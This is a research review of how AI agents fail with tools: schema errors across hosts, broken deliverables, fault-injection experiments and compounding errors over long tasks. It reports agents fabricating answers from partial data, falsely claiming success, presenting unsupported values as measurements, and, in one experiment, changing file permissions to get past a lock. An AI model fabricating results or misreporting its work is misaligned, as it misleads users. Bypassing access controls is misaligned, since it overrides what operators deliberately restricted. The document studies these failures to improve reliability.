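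### The same model on different hosts

Companies can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, and one might expect the same weights to make the same mistakes everywhere. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* shows large differences. It sends 4,000 requests to each company that hosts Kimi K2 and records what share of the resulting tool calls satisfy the schema. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025, for two versions of the model:

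| Host | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A host that ran one version of Kimi K2 without any invalid calls could still have trouble with the other. Valid calls can also come at the wrong time. Groq's hosted copy of Kimi K2 0905 made only valid calls, but it scored 69.5% on how closely its choices of when to call a tool matched those of Moonshot's own service. Repeated runs of Moonshot's service scored at least 82.7% when compared with each other.

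Moonshot sells access to its own models and uses its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in these results. But an investigation of vLLM, a free program that many companies use to run models, found specific bugs behind such differences. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first run of the 4,000 requests that produced 218 valid calls, when Moonshot's service had produced 1,286. There were three causes:

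- vLLM dropped a setting that the model's prompt template needed, so the prompt ended right after the user's message with no marker for the model's turn. The model continued the conversation in plain text.
- Where an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's brackets and labels into the prompt.
- The model sometimes labelled a call "search:2" when the parser expected "functions.search:2". The parser crashed on the missing dot and threw away a call that was otherwise fine.

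None of these faults is in the model's weights. Two occur in the first stage of a tool call, before the model has written anything. After the repairs, 1,007 of 1,325 calls (76%) were valid. Some of the remaining errors came from the model, which called tools that were not available in the current request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service blocks those calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet do for this model.

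Moonshot has since extended the verifier to six tests. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with its Kimi K2.6 model, Moonshot attributes many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings, and says its own service now enforces the right ones. It later noticed a large gap on one benchmark between its own service and another company's, and tests of more hosts showed such gaps were widespread. A tool-call error rate therefore describes a model on a particular host, and a company choosing a model by its published score should repeat the test on the host it plans to use.

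### Corrupt and incomplete deliverables

Finished work can be broken in the same ways as a tool call, but there is usually no schema to check it against. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI that contains 240 real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then judge whether it is at least as good as a paid professional's work.

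In the first round, in 2025, the best agent met that standard in 2.5% of projects. Scale AI went through hundreds of the failed submissions and found these problems:

| Problem | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Quality below a professional standard | 45.6% |
| Incomplete or malformed work, such as a video that breaks off or missing source files | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, unusable or empty files | 17.6% |
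| Inconsistencies between files in one project | 14.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some submissions had several problems. Since at least 97% of submissions failed, about one in six of all submissions contained files the client could not use.

Agents have improved a good deal since then. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) These rates don't show how many of the failed projects ended in corrupt files and how many in mediocre drawings. The 17.6% from 2025 is not a reliable estimate for today's agents. Corrupt files may well have declined faster than poor work, because an agent can check for them by opening each file before delivering it.

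The other problems are harder to check for. To find a missing source file, the agent or its harness has to turn the client's brief into a list of required files and compare that list with the files delivered. A video that should run for thirty seconds but stops after eight still passes a test of whether the file opens. Detecting poor-quality work, the largest group, requires someone who knows what a client would accept. A file that was sound at first can also deteriorate over many rounds of edits.

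### Code that runs and gives wrong results

In scientific computing, a result can pass every format check and still be badly wrong. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source system in which several agents carry out astrophysical research. Fourteen of their tasks involved CAMB, a program that calculates what cosmological theories predict about the microwave radiation left over from the early universe. Each required a curve, saved as a table of numbers. They ran each of these tasks ten times with each of three systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, for a total of 420 runs.

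The first check was on the form of the output. A run passed if it produced a file with at least two columns of numbers that covered at least 95% of the expected range and had at least 95% of the expected number of points. The second check measured how close the program's settings and the resulting curve were to a reference solution.

| System | Runs with a valid file | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
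| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The middle system's results were the most misleading. In about 47% of its runs, the code finished, the file had the right form and the main settings were acceptable, but the numbers were wrong. These runs made up roughly three-quarters of those that produced a valid file. GPT-4o-mini on its own scored worse but was less misleading, because most of its runs produced no usable file.

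With the documentation, CMBAgent did well on most tasks and failed almost completely on two. In one, most runs omitted a setting that controls how CAMB scales its output, so the curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent correctly calculated a separate value for each point on the curve but then replaced them all with their average. The documentation covered neither step. Plotting the first curve next to a published one would reveal the error at once, but checking the columns, range and number of points would not.

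GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of what current models would achieve. Rawat and Flek slightly overstate their case when they conclude that such systems do not mainly fail by crashing. A second set had four research problems with five runs each, and CMBAgent failed to finish four of the five runs on a problem about gravitational lenses.

The finished runs in that set had a different weakness. In one problem, CMBAgent had to use the brightness of exploding stars to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the universe's expansion rate. The data determine only the share of dark energy. CMBAgent got that almost exactly right, but it also presented the expansion rate as a measurement, although the value only reflected the range the agent had assumed at the start. Rawat and Flek describe the expansion rate as an unauthorised addition by the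 agent, but the prompt they print includes a request for both quantities. A fairer criticism is that the agent should have warned the user that the data could not determine the expansion rate.

In another problem, which involved estimating the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy, the five runs produced answers that differed by a factor of almost 1,000. Three runs also produced a physically implausible concentration of dark matter. One run's output mentioned the stretched shape of its uncertainty plot, but none of the outputs included a warning that the estimates might be wrong.

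## How agents respond when a tool returns an error or wrong data

The galaxy estimates were wrong even though the software worked. When a tool does fail, an agent can retry, try another method, report that it has no result, or continue with bad data. In nearly every experiment so far, agents handle faults that produce an error message much better than faults that return plausible but wrong data. Results conflict on whether reasoning and warnings help.

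### Breaking a tool on purpose

In an ordinary run, researchers rarely know exactly when a tool failed or what the right answer would have been, so they break the tools deliberately, a method they call fault injection. Kaynar and colleagues did this in their run with the truncated revenue records, where the correct total was $48,750.

1. The researchers choose a call to break. Each task names a tool and, where necessary, some text that the call must contain. In this run, the target was the call that read the revenue records.
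2. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the first call that matches.
3. The software returns a fault of a chosen type. Here it sent back half of the rows, correctly formatted and with no error message.
4. The run continues, and the agent chooses its own next steps. If it repeats the call, the fault type determines the result. Truncated data come back damaged every time, while a locked database opens on half of the retries.
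5. A grader compares the final answer with the known one. The agent reported 32,000.00, so the run counted as a fabrication.

Each task also had a second way to reach the answer, so an agent that noticed the missing rows could in principle have recovered. When a task has no single right answer, a researcher can do as Kraishan did and compare the end state with that of a clean run, in which nothing broke.

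A fault triggered by a particular tool call won't occur if the agent never makes that call. In Kraishan's experiments, faults tied to one tool occurred in only 71% to 74% of trials, and Kraishan excluded the other trials from the analysis. Kaynar and colleagues included runs in which the fault never occurred. Agents also reach the faulty call with different histories, which makes them harder to compare.

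*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by giving every agent the same recorded history of an online-shopping task, with the tool's result already in it, and letting the agent continue from there. Each of the 167 situations comes in three versions: the tool returns a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an open failure. The drawback is that the agent continues from steps it might never have taken itself.

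Outside the laboratory, tools also return wrong data without signalling an error. *RITE* gives the example of a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain. After an update, the tool that summarises users' interests labels this person "blockchain" instead of "local sports". *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, reports that the fault can also lie in the software that connects a tool to the agent.

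### Why partial data is worse than a refusal

RetryRealistic, a test environment by Kaynar and colleagues, has eight tools, which read files, write files, list folders, check whether a file exists, run commands, query databases, make web requests and do arithmetic. Most of them act on a real file system or database, so an agent that lacks permission to read a file gets the operating system's own error. The environment has nine types of fault and 30 tasks, which each need two to seven tool calls. Four agents attempted each task three times under every fault that applied to it, for 2,100 faulted runs in total.

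The share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Fabrications ranged from 6% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results by fault, for all four agents together:

| Fault | Does a retry work? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Never | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Never | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
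| Permission denied | Never | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Never | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | Never | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or page not found | Never | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

With partial data, agents were right far more often than after a permission denial, but they also fabricated far more often. A company that looked only at success rates would worry more about the permission denials, even though most of those runs ended with the agent admitting it had no answer.

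The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered. In some of these, the call returned only one row, which the software could not shorten. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. Their figures support this, but the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the model about 4%. Much of the rest presumably comes from the tasks and from chance.

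The faults in the table differ in more than the content of the result, so the table cannot show whether that content causes the fabrications. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which they broke the same call in the same way each time and varied only what came back. They used 27 of the tasks, with all four agents and three runs of each.

| What the broken call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
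|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The fabrication rate more than doubled when the tool returned partial data instead of a refusal. This is the best evidence in the study because only the content of the tool's response changed. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a refusal, so a weak agent may fabricate regardless of what the tool returns.

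An agent might also fabricate because it has tried and failed several times and is running out of steps. For faults that never clear, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed:

| Retries | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% | 129 |

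The agents that retried most fabricated least often, so desperation seems a poor explanation for fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues instead propose "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the damaged data when it first arrives and bases its answer on it.

But the number of retries seems to depend mainly on the kind of fault the agent met, so the table does not show that retrying makes agents fabricate less. Truncated data never produce a visible failure, so those runs always fall into the top row. Without the 554 runs in which an agent received partial or malformed data and repeated the call at most once, the top row's fabrication rate falls to about 16%. When access was denied, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried.

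Only 55 runs repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data, too few to show whether repeating the call helps. It might not have helped much in this environment, since the second result would have been damaged too.

Agents recovered from the "unavailable" message in 60.5% of runs but from a real permission denial in only 6.6%, probably because the operating system locks the file itself, so reading it with another tool doesn't help. Changing the file's permissions would have removed the lock, but the environment normally blocked this. When the researchers lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's success on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 4.2%. This counts as recovery in the experiment, but in a company somebody may have locked the file on purpose, and it would then be better for the agent to report that it had failed.

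### How often agents notice

Kraishan measured directly whether agents noticed a problem along the way, which is hard to tell from the final answers that Kaynar and colleagues graded. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments include a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Six models ran each task twice under each of five conditions, and two of them repeated everything with an altered prompt, for 1,920 trials in all.

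Three of the faults caused visible failures: a timeout, a missing tool and an unrecognised-argument error. In the other, the call appeared to succeed, but the software had changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field in the result. Each fault occurred only once, so an agent that repeated the call with the altered result would have received the correct data.

A judge model labelled whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Its input included the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. On 92 trials that a person also labelled, the model's labels matched the person's 86% of the time (kappa 0.69).

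Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. The rates for the three loud faults were within half a percentage point of each other, although these faults call for quite different responses. Kraishan infers that agents react to the error message more than to the content of the result.

The 58.8% overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly. If they would object at that rate whatever the result contained, the wrong value prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the trials where they would not have objected anyway, compared with 88% for loud faults.

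Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover from it. Within each type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but the link weakened and was no longer statistically clear once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models. Across all types, agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they missed it, but this comparison is misleading because quiet faults were both the hardest to notice and among the easiest to recover from.

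After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the type of fault. They usually changed the arguments, and fewer than 2% of trials contained three identical calls in a row. Simple retry loops therefore seem fairly rare, at least with a limit of 15 calls per trial.

### When two clean runs disagree

Kraishan counted a faulted run as recovered if it ended in exactly the same state as a clean run of the same task by the same model. This is fairer to weak models than comparing them with a perfect solution, because a model that cannot do the task at all is not marked down for the fault. But models choose their words partly at random, so even two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

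The recovery scores should therefore be compared with 63.3% rather than 100%. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched the clean run, a drop of less than four points, which is within the normal variation between runs. The drops for an unrecognised argument (59.2%) and an altered value (60.4%) are also within that variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

The baseline also differs between models. Two clean runs matched 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking, but 41.7% for DeepSeek-V3. A recovery rate of 40% would therefore be far below the baseline for Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to it for DeepSeek-V3.

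The 60.4% does not show that altered values are harmless, because Kraishan's score covers what the agent did to the environment but not what it told the user. Kaynar and colleagues' agent could have left every file in order and still reported $32,000 instead of $48,750, and a comparison of end states would have counted that as a recovery.

### Other tasks and stronger models

The gap between loud and quiet faults also appears with larger models. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that draw on 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which either produce an error message or return wrong data, and either clear on a retry or never do. With working tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.3%. With faults, they did much worse:

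| Fault | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, clears on retry | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong data, clears on retry | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong data, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

The low scores for wrong data are surprising, because an attentive reader would catch many of ToolMaze's faults. These include results that break the laws of physics, contradict themselves or lack required fields. Such faults are often easier to notice than a neatly truncated table, which can look complete.

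The standard prompt may contribute to the problem. It requires every fact to come from a tool and includes the instruction "Never substitute a tool result with internal knowledge", which an agent could take as a reason to accept a nonsensical result. In some tasks with a permanent fault, the agent should stop and report the problem, but only the prompt with the warning mentions that option. Some of the gain from the warning may therefore come from explaining what counts as success.

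ToolMaze also had a bug. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reused the benchmark and found that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept all of them in the context, so the model could continue as if they had all run. This may have lowered the scores of models that write several calls at once, in runs with and without faults, so the gap between loud and quiet faults is more reliable than the exact percentages.

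Zhu and colleagues also report that fault recovery improves less with model size than success on fault-free tasks does. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on those tasks but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a trend, since they come from several developers and differ in many ways besides size.

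Results from online shopping are similar but less extreme. Across ten recent models, Zhang and colleagues found that a plausible wrong value roughly halved the success rate, while explicit errors reduced it less. They also separated three steps at which a run can fail. Agents often did not notice the wrong value, did not always fetch the value again when they did notice, and did not always use the right value in the final answer after fetching it.

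*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. The agents could not see all the tools at once and had to search for the ones they needed. The researchers replaced some of the useful tools with versions that returned an error, returned a wrong value, or did a related but different job. Wrong values lowered accuracy the most for all four models in this comparison.

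When a tool returned wrong data, which could be as odd as a refund status of "tuna", agents passed it on as input to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. They never did this with an error message.

In *PlanBench-XL*, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 11.4%, but faulty tools were only part of the cause. Accuracy was about 30% when the researchers left one working route to the answer, and 11.4% when they left only the longest route. The drop from about 30% to 11.4% therefore reflects difficulty with long plans.

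Liu and colleagues also recorded how failed runs ended:

| Model | Most common ending | Share of failures, normal tools | Share of failures, some tools replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | States that it cannot give the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Gives a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Keeps searching until the run ends | 90.8% | 85.1% |

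Each model usually ended its runs in the same way when the tools changed. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than Kaynar and colleagues' figures imply, at least for how an agent stops when it is stuck. GPT-5.4 reported failure even though its prompt stated that every task had a solution. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat that as a failure to adapt, but a user would usually prefer it to an invented refund status.

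*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) departs from this pattern, since partial data appeared to do little harm and explicit refusals appeared to do the most. Agents working on simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses calls because it has received too many.

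These differences are small, and the study is weak evidence against the other studies. The experiment had 320 runs, 80 for each of three faults and 80 for a mixture of them, so the gap between partial responses and rate limits is three runs. The software broke each call with a probability of only about 17.5%, so many runs may have had no fault at all. Like Kraishan, Gupta checked the end state but not what the agent told the user. The tasks were also easy, since the same agents passed about 97% of them under normal conditions.

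### Does reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues' agents normally write out some reasoning before each action. When the researchers removed that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and from 38% to 52% of runs with partial data. The share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% and 45.5%), so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures.

Kraishan's results seem to contradict this. The study compared three reasoning models, which have an extra thinking phase, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models' rate of noticing faults was 9.3 percentage points lower, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered at about the same rate. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and not statistically clear for DeepSeek.

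Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with some reasoning and with none, while Kraishan compared models with different training. Kraishan's prompt asked all the models to work step by step, so the ordinary models probably reasoned in writing too. A little reasoning could therefore help a lot even if an extra thinking phase adds nothing.

The measurement may also have undercounted how often the reasoning models noticed faults. Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote after the faulty result, so an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. A reasoning model might deal with the problem in its thinking phase and then try something else. That would explain why these models changed course more often while seeming to notice faults less often, but Kraishan's data cannot confirm it.

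Kaynar and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence than Kraishan's result on whether an agent should reason before it acts, because it changed only one thing and measured the final answer. Kraishan's result is a reason not to assume that the reasoning version of a model will be safer.

Adding written reflection has no clear benefit. Gupta compared a simple agent that alternates reasoning and action with one that also writes a reflection after each failure. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

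### Why warnings help in some tests and not in others

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the studies, gave models 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, changed the number's magnitude or flipped its sign. Models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it, and some did far worse than with no calculator at all. Like the later studies, *Tools Fail* also tried telling models to be careful.

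| Study | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The calculator can be wrong, so verify its output | Correct answers: 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, 86% to 89% for GPT-4 |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report missing data and never invent a value | Fabrication: 15% to 6% after a permission denial, 38% to 40% with partial data |
| Kraishan | After each call, check whether the result is what you expected | Quiet faults noticed: 60.6% to 59.6% |
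| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may fail, so check that results make sense, and stop if no route works | Success with wrong data that clears on retry: 6.8% to 43.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.5% to 9.3% for MiniMax-M2.7 |

The most important difference is probably whether the agent could recognise the wrong result. A model can check a calculator by doing the sum itself, and it can see that a negative stock count is impossible. In these cases, a warning gives it a reason to use what it already knows. An agent that receives half of a table can't tell that rows are missing unless it knows how many to expect. Telling it to be honest does not help, because $32,000 is the correct total for the rows it received.

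Sun and colleagues' results support this explanation. Models rejected the calculator's output more often when more of its digits were wrong, and much less often when the correct answer was above a million, where they would have struggled to do the arithmetic themselves. If this explanation is right, a tool that returns the total number of rows along with the data might help more than any instruction in the prompt.

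The wording of the prompt also matters. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction covers what to report when data is missing, so it works best when an error message has already revealed the problem. Zhu and colleagues' prompt warns that tools fail, lists signs of bad data and explains when to stop.

Kraishan's standard prompt already included an instruction to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the extra line may have added little new information. By contrast, before the warning, Sun and colleagues gave their models no hint that the calculator could be wrong.

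Kraishan suggests another reason: Sun and colleagues' models had to consider a single result, while an agent has to spot the problem in the middle of a longer task. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because ToolMaze's tasks are also long and the warning helped several models there. Kraishan tested the instruction only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

Warnings can also make models too quick to reject a tool's output. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, a warning led the smaller models to reject many correct results. Reasoning first sometimes lowered accuracy too. Without a warning, it reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79% to 70%. Most of the errors that models made after reasoning were rejections of correct results, and the models had often miscopied the original problem into their reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues'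 honesty instruction did less harm, lowering the share of correct answers only from 45.6% to 44.9%.

### Training agents to recover

Training can change an agent's behaviour more than adding a sentence to the prompt can. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected failures into existing records of tool use and had GPT-5 write a suitable recovery for each. They trained four fairly small open-weight models on more than 50,000 of the resulting records. When a tool call fails, the trained agent also looks up the most similar case in a list of about 55 example failures and follows the recommended response.

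Gemma-3-12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.7%. The share of failures that ended with the agent falsely claiming success fell from 71% to 17%. The list of examples accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, the recovery rate was 61.4%.

GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may have learned partly to do what GPT-5 grades highly. The method also starts only after the agent has detected an error. Vuddanti and colleagues include malformed and inconsistent outputs among their failures, but a lookup that compares error messages can't help when a tool returns half of a table and reports success, because there is no error message to compare.

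## How one error carries into later steps

When half a table arrives without an error message, it stays in the agent's context, and every later step works from it. The model's own mistakes, such as a mistyped order number, carry forward too. In a longer task, errors have more chances to occur and spread, but the agent also has more chances to repair them.

### A simple model of long tasks

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the run. The chance of completing n steps is then

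P(success) = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks. But agents do repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs each one with probability r before it does any harm, the formula becomes

P(success) = (p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.5, each step survives 99.5% of the time, and the agent completes about 61% of 100-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the first formula around to find the length of task, H, that a model completes with success rate s:

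H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% extends this to about 693 steps, but the improvement would barely show in a benchmark of single steps.

Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimated completion rate too high or too low. Tasks differ in difficulty, so errors cluster in the hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, its average is still 99%, but it completes about 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% expected with independent errors.

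Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, which lowers the success rate of agents that repair some of their errors. Suppose an agent repairs half of its errors, but its first mistake, even if repaired, raises the error rate of all later steps from 1% to 5%. The agent would then complete about 46% of 100-step tasks instead of 61%. The success rate doesn't change for an agent that never repairs anything, because the first error has already ruined the run.

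Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared the simple model with 10,664 runs by nine language models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping account balances up to date. For each pairing of language model and task, Mittal fitted three curves to the success rates at different task lengths. The pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 pairings. In the other eight, the language model did almost perfectly up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

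The best fit among three curves can still be a poor fit. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links. The simple model, which assumes the same chance of failure at every link, predicts a success rate of 0.87², or about 76%, with sixteen links. The actual rate was 13%. The models are old and there seem to have been only about 15 runs at each length, but chance can hardly explain so large a gap.

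Mittal also found that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Part of this drop may be the same error counted repeatedly. If an account balance is wrong at step 5 and the agent adds the next deposit correctly, the balance at step 6 is still wrong. A test can show whether agents become more error-prone during a run only if it separates new errors from inherited ones.

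### Earlier mistakes in the context

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that separates new errors from those carried over from earlier turns. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. The researchers count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

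Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, possibly because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes.

To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, so length alone did little harm to them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue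 with more of them.

Reasoning seemed to solve the problem in Qwen3 models, the only ones on which Sinha and colleagues tested it. With thinking switched on, the models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Prompting models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results.

Later work suggests that reasoning helps less when the context contains a whole failed attempt. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with failed solutions in the context. Performance fell most in the smaller open-weight models and less in frontier models. Even when the earlier attempt was labelled incorrect, new solutions still tended to follow its structure. This does not necessarily contradict Sinha and colleagues, because their histories contained only totals, which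 a model can ignore and recalculate, while a failed solution includes a line of reasoning that the model can follow.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) placed randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the context. When the models then chose incorrectly, they repeated one of those answers over 75% of the time. Some repetition would happen by chance, since each question has only a few wrong options. But the models also became more certain of their choices after seeing answers in the context, including wrong ones.

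None of these experiments had files or accounts that a mistake could damage. To find evidence from more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues reviewed agent failures that another team had annotated on three benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The estimates are loose because they searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

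An earlier error can also be useful if the agent has repaired it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when they were of the same type as the first, and from 47.5% when they were of a different type. The study concludes that agents reuse the earlier fix, but an agent may also recover both times because it finds errors of that type easy to fix. Either way, r in the simple model is not a constant.

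### Why deleting the mistake may not help

Shortening the history can remove errors that could cause more errors, but it helped in one study and hurt in another. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns in the running-total task, it kept going for longer. In Mittal's tests, success fell faster as tasks grew when the harness shortened the history and carried the current state forward. In the running-total task, the model needs only the latest total from its past answers. Mittal suggests that in the other tasks the shortened history removed intermediate work that the agent still relied on.

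*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. It points out that clearing the context removes the bad example but also the information about why the call failed.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises the strongest objection, which is that deleting an action from an agent's record does not reverse the action's effects. If the harness deletes the support agent's call that refunded order 48231 instead of 48213, the payment system still shows the refund, but the agent no longer has a record of issuing it. The agent may then refund the right order without reversing the wrong refund. To undo the mistake, the harness has to restore the accounts as well as the context. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

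### Errors that stop, vanish or reach the user

A wrong value can stop the work, have no effect on the result or reach the user. In an example from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks about Australia and the tool requires a country code. If the agent enters "Australia", the call fails and the agent has a chance to correct it. If it enters "US", the call succeeds and the agent continues with data about the wrong country.

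Four of their five types of wrong argument resemble errors in ToolScan: invented argument names, missing values, badly formatted values, and off-task values, such as "US" in this example. The fifth is an extra argument, such as a limit on the number of results that the user never asked for. The call usually still goes through, but the extra argument narrows the results.

To see what causes each type of error, Xiong and colleagues collected 600 runs for each of four models and repeated them with 15 kinds of disturbance, such as an error in a tool's documentation or a missing detail in the user's request. Removing one detail from the request led to off-task values in 42% to 59% of runs. The models mostly guessed the missing detail, so a problem that could have stopped the work carried into the rest of it. Some of these errors would have happened even with the full request, since GPT-3.5 Turbo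 used off-task values in about 19% of runs when only the naming style of fields in a tool's results changed. Invented argument names, which are the easiest to catch, occurred in fewer than 4% of runs under every disturbance.

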